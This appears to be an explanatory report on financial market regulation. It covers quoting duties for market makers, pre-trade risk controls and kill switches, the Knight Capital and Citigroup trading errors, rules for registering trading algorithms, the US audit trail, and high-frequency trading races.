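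Suppose every investor holds 100 shares. Some then suffer a shock to their other income that changes their exposure to the risk that the shares carry. Because these investors can't trade all the time, they expect to be stuck with some of this risk, so they would now prefer an exposure of only 90 shares. The shock adds the equivalent of 20 shares to one investor's exposure, bringing it to 120, which is 30 too many. It takes 20 away from another's, bringing it to 80, which is 10 too few.

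In the model, each trader's gain from trading has two parts. One is the same for both traders, and the other grows with the square of this distance, so it is 900 for the seller and 100 for the buyer. If entering the market costs the equivalent of 400 and the shared part is small, only the seller enters. The seller then has to trade with the market makers, who are always present but buy only at a lower price.

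A companion paper, *Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare* (Huang and Wang, 2008), models how many investors choose to become market makers. An investor can pay in advance to be present throughout, or wait and pay to enter once the need arises. In one numerical example, entering late costs 0.4 units of wealth. Everybody becomes a market maker if constant presence costs less than 0.179, and nobody does if it costs more than 0.247. Just below that upper limit, about 9% of investors are still market makers, so a tiny rise in the cost can remove them all.

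In Huang and Wang's model, the problem is that too few investors commit to being in the market before a crash, not that they leave during one. Those who commit bear the full cost of a presence that benefits everyone, so compulsion can help. When constant presence costs 0.2 and late entry costs between 0.13 and 0.20, forcing every investor to pay for constant presence leaves them all better off, even though each could have entered later for less. Huang and Wang interpret designated market makers as a form of this compulsion. However, their calculation assumes that every investor is compelled, while a real quoting duty applies to only a few firms.

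The model also gives a reason not to make late entry too easy. With the cost of constant presence still at 0.2, about 17% of investors act as market makers when late entry costs slightly more than 0.281, and none do when it costs slightly less. The model contains no halts, but by the same logic, a halt that gives latecomers an easy chance to buy might weaken the incentive to be in the market beforehand.

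Real firms can also stop quoting partway through a price drop. A market maker that earns two cents a share from the spread has no reason to keep bidding if it expects the price to drop another ten cents before it can resell.

### Stub quotes and the ban of 2010

On 6 May 2010, market makers in US shares had a duty to keep quoting both a buying and a selling price. The SEC (2010) explained that they could nominally comply by using stub quotes, which are set far from the going price. The exchange NYSE Arca offered a ready-made order for this purpose, with a bid of one cent and an offer to sell at twice the previous day's closing price.

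The exchanges and FINRA proposed a ban in September 2010, and the SEC approved it on 5 November, with a planned start on 6 December. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes* (2010) sets the permitted distances from the best bid or offer on any exchange.

| Shares | Furthest a new quote may be | Distance at which the market maker must move it closer |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the single-stock circuit breakers, 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. | 8% | 9.5% |
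| The same shares at the start and end of the day | 20% | 21.5% |
| All other shares | 30% | 31.5% |

If the best bid for a large company's shares is $50, a market maker may bid as little as $46. If the best bid then rises to $50.83, the $46 bid is 9.5% away, and the market maker has to raise it to at least $46.76.

The duty requires much less when the price is falling. Nasdaq offered to post the required quotes automatically and to move each one once the market came within 4% of it. In the example, when the best bid has fallen to $47.90, Nasdaq replaces the $46 bid with one at about $44.07. In a gradual fall, the bid can keep moving down without ever being filled. It is filled only if a large order or a very fast fall reaches it before Nasdaq moves it. The quantity can also be small. The NYSE's version of the rule requires a quote for at least one round lot, normally 100 shares, which at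 $46 is a commitment to buy $4,600 worth.

The ban therefore limited how absurd prices could get without adding many buyers. The SEC's stated aims were similarly modest. It expected the new standards to reduce the risk of trades at irrational prices and to keep quotes somewhat related to market prices.

The later price bands made even this limit less important. If the reference price is $50, LULD forbids any trade in a large company's shares below $47.50, so nobody can sell to the market maker at $46. The quoting duty is also suspended during a halt and returns only after the first ordinary trade on the listing exchange. The SEC accepted this so that market makers could take in important news, but they therefore need not bid while the exchange looks for a reopening price.

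### Closer quotes for part of the day

Designated market makers on the NYSE have a stricter duty in addition to the general one. The exchange assigns a designated market maker to each listed company. The market maker must quote the company's stock at the best bid or offer in the whole market for at least 15% of the trading day, or 10% if a million or more shares trade each day. It also helps run the opening and closing auctions. In return, the exchange gives it better rebates and some trading privileges.

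In the European Union, whether a firm has a duty to quote depends on how it already trades. MiFID II requires firms whose algorithms pursue a market-making strategy to sign a written agreement with the exchange and provide liquidity "on a regular and predictable basis". Under the detailed rules, which took effect in 2018, a firm must sign if it posts buy and sell quotes at competitive prices, in sizes that differ by no more than 50%, for at least half of the trading hours on at least half of the days in a month. The agreement must commit the firm to quoting for at least half of the trading hours each day.

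This mostly commits a firm to what it was already doing, and a firm that quotes slightly less than half the time has no obligation. Setting the requirement as a share of the day also does little to keep firms quoting during a short crash. The fall in the E-mini on 6 May 2010 lasted about 13 minutes, or 2.5% of an 8.5-hour European trading day. A firm could stop quoting for the whole fall, quote for 97% of the day and still meet its obligation.

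EU law treats stressed and exceptional conditions differently. Stressed conditions are large short-term changes in price and volume, and include the period after trading resumes from a volatility halt. The duty to quote continues under stressed conditions. For liquid shares, exchange-traded funds, and the futures and options based on them, the exchange must also offer firms a reward for quoting then.

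Exceptional circumstances suspend the duty. They include war, cyber sabotage, disorderly trading, and volatility extreme enough to trigger safeguards in most of the instruments on a market segment. A firm may also stop if, for example, a faulty data feed prevents it from managing its risks prudently. A collapse in one company's shares would therefore normally leave the duty in place, but a crash that halted trading in most shares would suspend it.

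### What a duty without an excuse would cost

If firms are excused from a duty to keep quoting in exceptional conditions, the duty can lapse in the kind of crash it was written for. Removing that exception makes the duty expensive, because a firm will accept it only if somebody pays for it in calm times.

Suppose a crash comes on one trading day in 1,000, and a firm that keeps buying through it loses $5 million (both figures are invented). The duty then costs the firm $5,000 a day on average. Its rivals are free to leave, so they don't have this cost and can quote narrower spreads on ordinary days. This competition keeps the firm from recovering the money through its own spreads, so the exchange has to pay it at least $5,000 a day.

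Even this payment may not keep the firm in the market, because leaving when the crash comes saves it $5 million. If the exchange can do no more than end the contract, the firm loses nothing of value on balance, since the payments only covered its expected losses. Suppose the contract would otherwise run for another 2,500 trading days, or about ten years. Ignoring interest, the exchange would have to pay $7,000 a day before losing the contract cost the firm as much as staying. Alternatively, the firm could put down a $5 million deposit and lose it by leaving. That would allow a lower daily payment, but the firm would want compensation for tying up the money.

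Exchanges can compensate market makers for a duty to quote with rebates or privileges, and a regulator can widen the tick size so that they earn a larger spread. But no compensation gives a firm unlimited capital. The E-mini sale of 6 May 2010 was more than twelve times as large as the largest combined position of the intermediaries in that market. A duty to buy without limit would have bankrupted some firms in a sale of that size, so a workable duty has to set a quantity as well as a price.

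### Who stays when prices move sharply

Firms with no duty to quote do not always leave stressed markets. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) studied how firms that Nasdaq classified as HFT traded during the largest 0.1% of price changes. On average, these firms supplied liquidity, trading against the move and absorbing the imbalance that other traders created. The researchers found little evidence that HFT firms caused the moves. But when several stocks moved sharply at the same time, the HFT firms took more liquidity than they supplied.

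Each stock has about two of these extreme moves a day on average, because the study used ten-second intervals and a US trading day has 2,340 of them. The result for extreme moves in several stocks at once is closer to what happened in 2010. It also shows a weakness in the EU's exemption for exceptional circumstances. Under this exemption, firms with a duty to quote must continue when one stock collapses, even though firms that quote voluntarily tend to help then anyway, but may stop when most stocks are in trouble.

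Sokolov (2017), in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, is more optimistic about voluntary quoting. In 60 large Canadian stocks, the best quote opposing a price move averaged 2,034 shares during the largest 10% of moves and 1,238 during the rest. The gap was much smaller in small US stocks, where the averages were 203 and 178 shares. However, the average large move in the Canadian sample was about 0.13%, and firms that quote more during moves of that size may still stop quoting during a fall of 5%.

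The Toronto Stock Exchange has both voluntary and designated market makers, and researchers can use its records to compare them. Anand and Venkataraman (2015), in *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making*, found that market makers cut back together when conditions became unfavorable, both within a stock and across stocks. This happened even in large stocks and among the most active firms. The designated market maker partly made up for these withdrawals in both large and small stocks.

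This is the best evidence that a duty to quote can work while other firms are pulling back. But it concerns recurring shortages on one exchange, and a crash would be a harder test. Designated market makers also receive benefits, which may explain the result as much as the duty does.

The Toronto market makers took part more and earned higher profits when a stock became more volatile, so volatility did not drive them away. *Should Exchanges impose Market Maker obligations?*, an earlier paper by Anand and Venkataraman, lists low trading volume and one-sided orders as conditions in which holding stock is risky for market makers. If most orders are to sell, a market maker can buy easily but struggles to resell. The EU's definition of stressed conditions is based on changes in price and volume, so it may reward firms for quoting when they would have stayed anyway. A measure of how one-sided the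 orders are might identify the risky periods better.

Two unrelated technical faults in July 2015 provide a cleaner test of whether designated market makers matter. They stopped trading on two US exchanges in the same week, each time while all the other exchanges stayed open. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) uses the faults as a natural experiment. Liquidity fell, even on the exchanges that stayed open, when the NYSE stopped on 8 July and the market lost designated market makers, but it did not change when the other exchange stopped and the market lost only voluntary market makers.

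The NYSE was closed from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. According to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016), total trading in shares of NYSE-listed companies that day was well within its usual range, because other exchanges took over much of the business. But Clark-Joseph and colleagues found that investors faced significantly wider spreads.

The designated firms could have quoted on the exchanges that were still open, where their NYSE duty did not apply. The wider spreads suggest that they did not fully replace their usual quotes there, so either the duty or the benefits attached to it had probably been keeping some quotes in the market. The comparison is imperfect because the NYSE also lists these shares, so its failure may have worried traders more than the other exchange's failure did. The outage also didn't test whether designated market makers would keep buying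 through a crash, because the rest of the market was working.

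## Risk controls, kill switches and registration of trading programs

Regulators use quoting duties to keep working programs in the market. They also want to keep the orders of faulty programs out, and for this they rely mostly on the firms that run the programs. A firm must check its orders before they reach an exchange and be able to cancel them immediately. In some countries it must also register its programs or label their orders.

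### One order and the checks it has to pass

Suppose a program places an order to buy 5,000 shares at up to $40.20 each, when the last trade was at $40. Before the order leaves the broker's computer, it must pass several pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can reject it. The limits in the table are invented.

| Control | Limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 3% of the last price, so at most $41.20 | $40.20 |
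| Size cap | 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares |
| Value cap | $500,000 | $201,000 |
| Credit limit | $10 million in holdings and waiting orders | $9 million already in use, $9.2 million with this order |
| Message throttle | 100 messages a second | The 80th message this second |

The order passes every check. With an extra zero in the share count, it would fail the size cap, the value cap and the credit limit.

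A program that repeatedly sends the same correct-looking order is harder to catch because each copy passes the checks on price and size. The credit limit stops the fifth copy, which would bring the total to $1,005,000 when only $1 million of credit was left. This works only if the limit counts orders that have not traded yet. If it counts only completed trades, the program can keep sending copies until the first trades appear in the firm's records.

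A kill switch cancels orders that have already reached the exchange but have not yet been carried out. According to ESMA, a firm should be able to withdraw all or any part of its orders immediately with a single decision. The switch cannot reverse a completed trade, so its value depends on how quickly somebody uses it. In 2010 the SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would send orders worth $720 million.

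### Who has to run the checks

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced what is usually called the Market Access Rule. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, so the crash did not prompt it. The rule mainly targeted "naked" access, in which a customer sent orders straight to an exchange under a broker's identification code without the broker checking them first. The broker was legally responsible for those orders but might not know about them until they had traded.

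Since July 2011, a broker with access to an exchange has needed controls to reject orders that appear to be errors or that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must keep direct control of these controls, although it may leave some to a customer that is itself a registered broker. It must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Brokers are a sensible place for the checks because a broker can add up a customer's orders across all exchanges, which no single exchange can do. The rule binds every broker, but each broker chooses its own limits, and a limit set far too high to avoid inconvenience gives little protection.

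The European Union also regulates programs before they start trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), part of the detailed rules under MiFID II, requires firms to test new or substantially changed programs away from the live market. The tests must show that the program behaves as intended, still works in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. Before the program is released, a designated person must approve it, and the firm must limit how many securities it may trade, how many exchanges it may trade on and how many orders it may send.

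Every year the firm also has to test its systems with twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This test may be easy after six quiet months. More fundamentally, a firm can test its own program but not its competitors' programs. It can replay the prices of an old crash, but the other traders in the recording will not react to the new program's orders.

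The same regulation requires a second kind of throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on. It also requires firms to generate alerts within five seconds of a problem.

Exchanges have duties too. In the US, Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and some large private trading systems to test their computers, maintain backups and report serious faults. It does not cover ordinary brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A companion EU regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), reproduced in the FCA's handbook, requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second, which gives the venue some protection even if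 the member's own throttle fails.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The Market Access Rule had applied for a year when a software fault cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. The most detailed account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

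The fault was in a router that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The router had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares as the small orders traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the router, which left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop, and did not retest it.

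In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, where the flag still started Power Peg. Nobody noticed the mistake, because Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

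From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, well before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". These were the first signs of trouble, but Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for unmatched trades, but could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

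In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

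A size cap would not have helped, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight had a price collar set at 9.5% from the best quote, but it did not apply to these orders because they arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

A limit on the total would have helped a lot. The account for unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute on average, enough to pass the limit in about a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to memorize them, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, a check that would have caught the fault directly.

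Knight had reviewed its controls for the new rule, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router failed. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that system without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

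Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). Its trading loss was about 38 times as large and brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A fine of this size was unlikely to make the firm careful enough if the prospect of such a loss had not.

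### Citigroup's mistaken basket, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, controls at Citigroup's London brokerage stopped most of a far larger mistake. Two UK regulators investigated it: the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the orders through Citigroup's systems, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds the history of earlier warnings.

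On the morning of 2 May, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked a single figure, the basket's value at a benchmark price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

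| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Traders could override the soft blocks in Citigroup's order-entry system but not the hard blocks. The basket set off 711 warnings in one pop-up box, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. One click overrode all the soft ones. The whole basket had a soft limit of $100 million, but the warning for it did not show the basket's size because of the missing market data. A final box showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

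The important missing control was a hard limit on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and in 2022 it was set at $4 billion. That was about 70 times the intended sale, but it would still have cancelled every order. London's hard limit was $2 billion for each company's shares, so a basket of 349 companies could have approached $700 billion without exceeding it.

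Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far. Citigroup had loosened it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and had not reviewed it since. An index of European shares was down just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, so the old setting would have stopped more of the orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide to its findings from examining US firms, mentions similar lapses at firms that have no adequate procedure for reversing temporary increases in credit limits.

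Staff who should have watched the orders did not stop them either. The responsible team had handed over to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders, and that desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It was busy calling other desks to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later.

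The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the cancellation went through at 9:10:30. It didn't sell more partly because the algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day. This gave the trader nearly 14 minutes to notice, though nobody had intended it as a safety control.

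The hundreds of billions in the table are therefore a poor measure of the losses that the controls prevented, because the market could never have absorbed sales on that scale and the exchanges' own halts would probably have interrupted them. The table is better evidence of which checks worked. The hard blocks worked as intended, although their limits were much too high, while the soft blocks and human monitoring added almost nothing.

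Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid about £62 million in fines, more than the error itself had cost. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them, a test that might have exposed the gaps.

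Controls can also cause errors. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move a holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the closing price. The two orders were safe only as a pair, but the exchange's limit of €20 million applied to each order separately. Both orders exceeded the limit, so the exchange rejected them, as the control was designed to do. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and submitted 2 million shares of it in time for the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

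The famous failures make pre-trade controls look worse than they are, because there is no public record of the bad orders these controls reject. But FINRA's list of recent findings suggests that the weaknesses at Knight and Citigroup are not unusual. The list includes unreasonably high limits, checks that leave out certain types of order, and separate control systems whose results nobody combines.

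### Four meanings of registration

"Registration" can mean that a regulator requires a firm to register itself, its programmers or its programs. These requirements differ in what the regulator learns and when.

| Requirement | What the authority gains | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| The firm needs a licence | Power to inspect the firm and to exclude it | Germany, EU |
| People who design programs must qualify | A list of responsible people who have passed an exam | FINRA |
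| Each order carries a program's identity | A way to find out which program acted | Germany, EU, India |
| The authority can see the code | A way to study why the program acted | Regulation AT (withdrawn) |

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 required HFT firms that traded for their own account to get a licence from BaFin, the German financial regulator. Traders also had to mark orders that came from an algorithm and identify the algorithm. MiFID II brought similar requirements to the whole EU in 2018, and its labels distinguish the program used to decide on a trade from the program used to carry it out. An authority can also ask a firm to describe its strategies, limits and tests.

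Labels let a firm use a kill switch on one program without shutting down the rest. For this reason, the EU rules require a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. These labels are also the nearest market equivalent to the identity schemes some researchers propose for AI agents.

Since 2017, FINRA has required people at member firms to register as securities traders and pass an exam if they are mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing a trading algorithm. The same applies to those who supervise this work from day to day.

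The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT (Automated Trading) was the most disputed of these rules because it would have given the government access to source code. Under the first version, in 2015, many futures trading firms would have had to register and keep their code in a repository that the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect without a subpoena. Supporters argued that investigators could not explain a disruption without seeing the program behind it. Trading firms replied that the code was their most valuable secret and that the government might leak it or lose it to hackers. They also wanted to keep the subpoena process, which lets a firm object before handing anything over.

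In 2016 the CFTC revised the proposal so that its commissioners would have to approve such a request, but it still did not require a subpoena. The agency withdrew the whole plan in 2020. Instead, it adopted three general principles that require futures exchanges to have rules and controls against disruptive electronic trading.

India's framework is aimed at small investors who trade through programs. The securities regulator, SEBI, published it in February 2025 and, after several delays, made it binding on all stockbrokers from 1 April 2026. The exchange must approve a broker's algorithm before clients can use it, and every order carries an identifier from the exchange. A company that sells algorithms must register with the exchange, and it also needs a research analyst licence if it keeps the logic secret from users. Investors who write their own programs must register them only if the programs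 exceed a set number of orders per second.

China's securities regulator requires traders to report before they begin program trading. Its rules took effect in October 2024, and the stock exchanges' more detailed versions have applied since July 2025. Traders must give details of the account, the source of its money, the type of strategy and the software. An account counts as high-frequency if it sends and cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. High-frequency traders must report more, including where their servers are and how they tested the system.

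India exercises the most control before a program trades, because an exchange can refuse to admit it. China collects much the same information about the trader but relies more on monitoring afterwards, and the EU lets the firm decide whether to release a program.

### The US audit trail

The US has put more effort into a common record of orders than into registering programs. The SEC adopted Rule 613 to create this record in July 2012. The resulting database, the consolidated audit trail (CAT), tracks orders in shares and options from entry through any changes, cancellation or trade. The SEC says it is meant to help regulators analyse and reconstruct market events. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* traces its creation to the events of 2010.

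The exchanges and FINRA, which run the database, approved a budget of about $249 million for it for 2025, according to an SEC notice. Exchanges often pass their costs on to brokers, and in 2025 the trading firm Citadel Securities won a lawsuit over the funding.

On 27 March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved cuts that it expected to save $50–70 million a year, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of that budget. The operators may now delete data older than three years and process new data more slowly. They no longer have to record messages that an exchange rejected, and they have to make provisional links between the stages of an order only if a regulator asks for them.

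Rejected messages can be useful evidence when a program goes wrong, because a faulty program may send many orders that an exchange refuses. The three-year limit could hurt slow investigations. US authorities charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash. He traded futures, which the audit trail does not cover, but in a similar case involving shares, the data might be gone unless an investigator had saved a copy.

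In April 2026 the SEC (2026) also asked for public comment on the purpose, management and funding of the audit trail. On 10 August its chairman described his plans in a letter to the head of the committee that runs the audit trail. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, told his staff to draft a proposal to rescind Rule 613 and have exchanges, FINRA and brokers report to the SEC or an organisation it chooses. They would keep using the present computers and reporting formats. Staff are also considering public money and transaction fees as sources of funding. Atkins expects the change to take until late 2027, and Rule 613 still applies for now.

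### Whether registration prevents anything

We can test the four kinds of registration against the two best-documented failures. Knight was already a licensed broker and a FINRA member. An exam for people who design algorithms would probably not have covered the technician who failed to copy the new code to one server, because that work is not design. Giving inspectors access to the code would not have helped much either, because the new program contained nothing about the eighth server, where the old program was still running.

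Citigroup's mistaken sale began when a trader entered a number in the wrong field, and the selling algorithm performed as the firm expected. The UK had by then applied MiFID II's licensing, labelling and testing rules for more than four years, but they did not prevent the sale.

Labels might have shortened the Knight failure. Knight's staff could not tell which system was filling the account for unmatched trades, and they would have known what to switch off if a label had identified the old function. The firm must be able to read labels in real time for this to work, because a label that only the regulator sees the next day comes too late to stop a failure.

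Traceability may also deter people who break the rules on purpose. A spoofer who expects an investigator to connect the orders has more reason not to place them. This doesn't apply to accidents, such as a server left without an update, because nobody plans them.

Comparisons between countries are unlikely to show whether these rules work. Germany introduced labels earlier than its neighbours, but the same act also brought in licences and limits on order messages, so a later change in German trading could have come from any of the three. Large failures of single programs are also rare enough that several years without one prove little.

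The evidence that registration helps explain failures is much stronger. Kirilenko and colleagues could describe who bought and sold in the Flash Crash because the futures records identified the account on each side of every trade. Such explanations can improve later rules, so registration may indirectly prevent some failures years later.

### When every program passes its checks

Pre-trade controls would have rejected few orders on 6 May 2010, because the large selling program and most of the programs that traded with it worked as intended.

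A price collar is a poor defence because it moves with the market. With the 3% collar from the earlier example, a sell order 1% below the last trade passes. If it trades, that sets a new last price, and the next order can be 1% lower again. After ten such sales the price is down nearly 10%, and no order has come close to the limit. Size caps have a similar weakness when a program sells a large holding in small pieces.

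Credit limits can even add to a cascade. A market maker that buys while the price falls uses up its limit. The control then rejects its next bid but will usually still accept a sale, because a sale reduces the position. This protects the firm but leaves the market with one fewer buyer.

Automatic shutdowns have the same effect on a larger scale, as they did in individual shares on 6 May. EU rules now require a firm to be able to shut down a program without creating disorderly trading conditions. A firm can plan for this if it leaves the market alone, but it cannot know how many of its competitors' systems are about to shut down at the same moment.

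## Speed bumps and batch auctions

A firm that checks every order it sends can still join the race for speed, in which rivals' spending on faster equipment cancels out. Some exchanges have tried to weaken the race with short delays called speed bumps. A group of economists wants to end it with batch auctions, which match many orders at once, at a single price, instead of one at a time.

### Why the market maker usually loses

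*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the race for speed to the way exchanges process orders, one at a time in order of arrival. Even if public news reaches ten firms at the same instant, the exchange still has to put one of them first, and that firm profits even though it knew nothing the others didn't.

Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share worth $50. One of them acts as market maker, bidding $49.99 for a share and offering to sell one at $50.01. Then an index future jumps, and all ten learn at once that the share is worth $50.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while the other nine send orders to buy at $50.01. Each message is equally likely to arrive first, so nine times in ten the market maker sells at $50.01 and loses four cents.

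It has to recover these losses from ordinary investors through the spread. Let *h* be half the spread in cents, and suppose that *k* investors trade with the market maker for every five-cent jump. Per jump, the market maker earns *kh* from investors and loses 0.9(5 − *h*) on average. A firm that only snipes earns 0.1(5 − *h*). Firms are free to choose either role, so the spread settles where both pay equally well:

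*kh* − 0.9(5 − *h*) = 0.1(5 − *h*), which gives *h* = 5/(*k* + 1).

With four investors per jump, *h* is one cent, as in the example. Each of the ten firms then makes 0.4 cents per jump, and the four investors pay the whole four cents.

The number of firms does not appear in the formula for *h*. With a hundred firms, the market maker would lose 99 races in 100, but each sniper would also win less often, and the spread would stay the same. Faster equipment doesn't change the spread either if everybody buys it. Firms keep joining the race or spending more on speed until the cost uses up their profit, so the investors' four cents end up paying for cables, microwave towers and engineers. Market makers have no other costs in the model, so without sniping the spread would fall to zero.

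Budish and colleagues compared the prices of the S&P 500 future in Chicago and the fund SPY in New York. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had shortened the gaps, but they were about as frequent and as profitable as before. The economists estimated that trading on the gaps in this one pair was worth about $75 million a year.

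### Measuring the race in London

If nine firms try to buy the same stale offer, an ordinary record of the order book shows the one successful trade but not the eight failed orders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, therefore uses the messages in which an exchange tells a firm that its order or cancellation came too late. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies. The data cover 43 trading days in 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

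The three researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, on the same side of the same share, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The attempts also had to be so close together that the second participant could not have been responding to the first. The longest gap they allowed was the exchange's processing time plus 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), the fastest reaction in the data. This was typically about 180 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

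| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per FTSE 100 share | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5–10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2, or just over half a tick |
| Races in which a sniper beat any cancellation | About 90% |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

The races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a combined 0.043 seconds a day. They were so close that in about 4% of them, the message that reached the exchange slightly later won because of a random difference in processing time.

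The 90% in the table matches the nine in ten in the example, but for a different reason. The average London race had only three or four participants, and in most races nobody tried to cancel. The six leading firms did about 80% of the sniping but had posted only 42% of the quotes that snipers hit, so many of the stale quotes belonged to slower firms. A slow market maker can survive in the model even if it loses every race. In the example, it earns four cents from investors, loses four cents at each jump, and breaks even because it spends nothing on speed.

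Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that sniping costs other traders about £53 for every £1 million they trade. Since crossing the spread cost a little over £300 per £1 million, they conclude that trading would be 17% cheaper in a market without sniping. They estimate the yearly total at about £60 million for the UK and $5 billion worldwide, for shares alone. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two attempts must be to count as a race. If attempts up to three milliseconds apart count, races make up as much as 44% of FTSE 100 volume, though a window that long probably includes firms reacting to one another.

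The figures are 11 years old and come from one exchange, and the 17% assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors. They are still much better than the evidence available when the argument began. In 2013 Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on high frequency trading* published a reply from an anonymous high-frequency trader, who agreed that the race wasted money but guessed the cost at about $1 billion a year. The trader considered this small for so large a market and thought batch auctions would do far more harm. The London data partly support the view that the cost is small, because somebody who invests £10,000 loses about 50 pence to sniping, though the saving would be worthwhile for a pension fund that trades billions.

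### Three ways to weaken the race

| Rule | Who waits | What happens after the five-cent jump |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on all orders | Everyone | The cancellation and the nine buy orders all arrive later, and the market maker still loses nine times in ten |
| Delay on orders that take liquidity | The nine snipers | The market maker cancels before the buy orders arrive |
| Batch auction | Everyone, until the interval ends | The market maker can nearly always cancel in time, and otherwise the snipers have to outbid each other |

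The US exchange IEX sends every incoming order through a coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. The delay protects orders that IEX itself reprices, but not ordinary quotes like those of the market maker in the example. An investor can peg an order to the midpoint of the best bid and ask across all exchanges, and IEX moves the order whenever those prices change.

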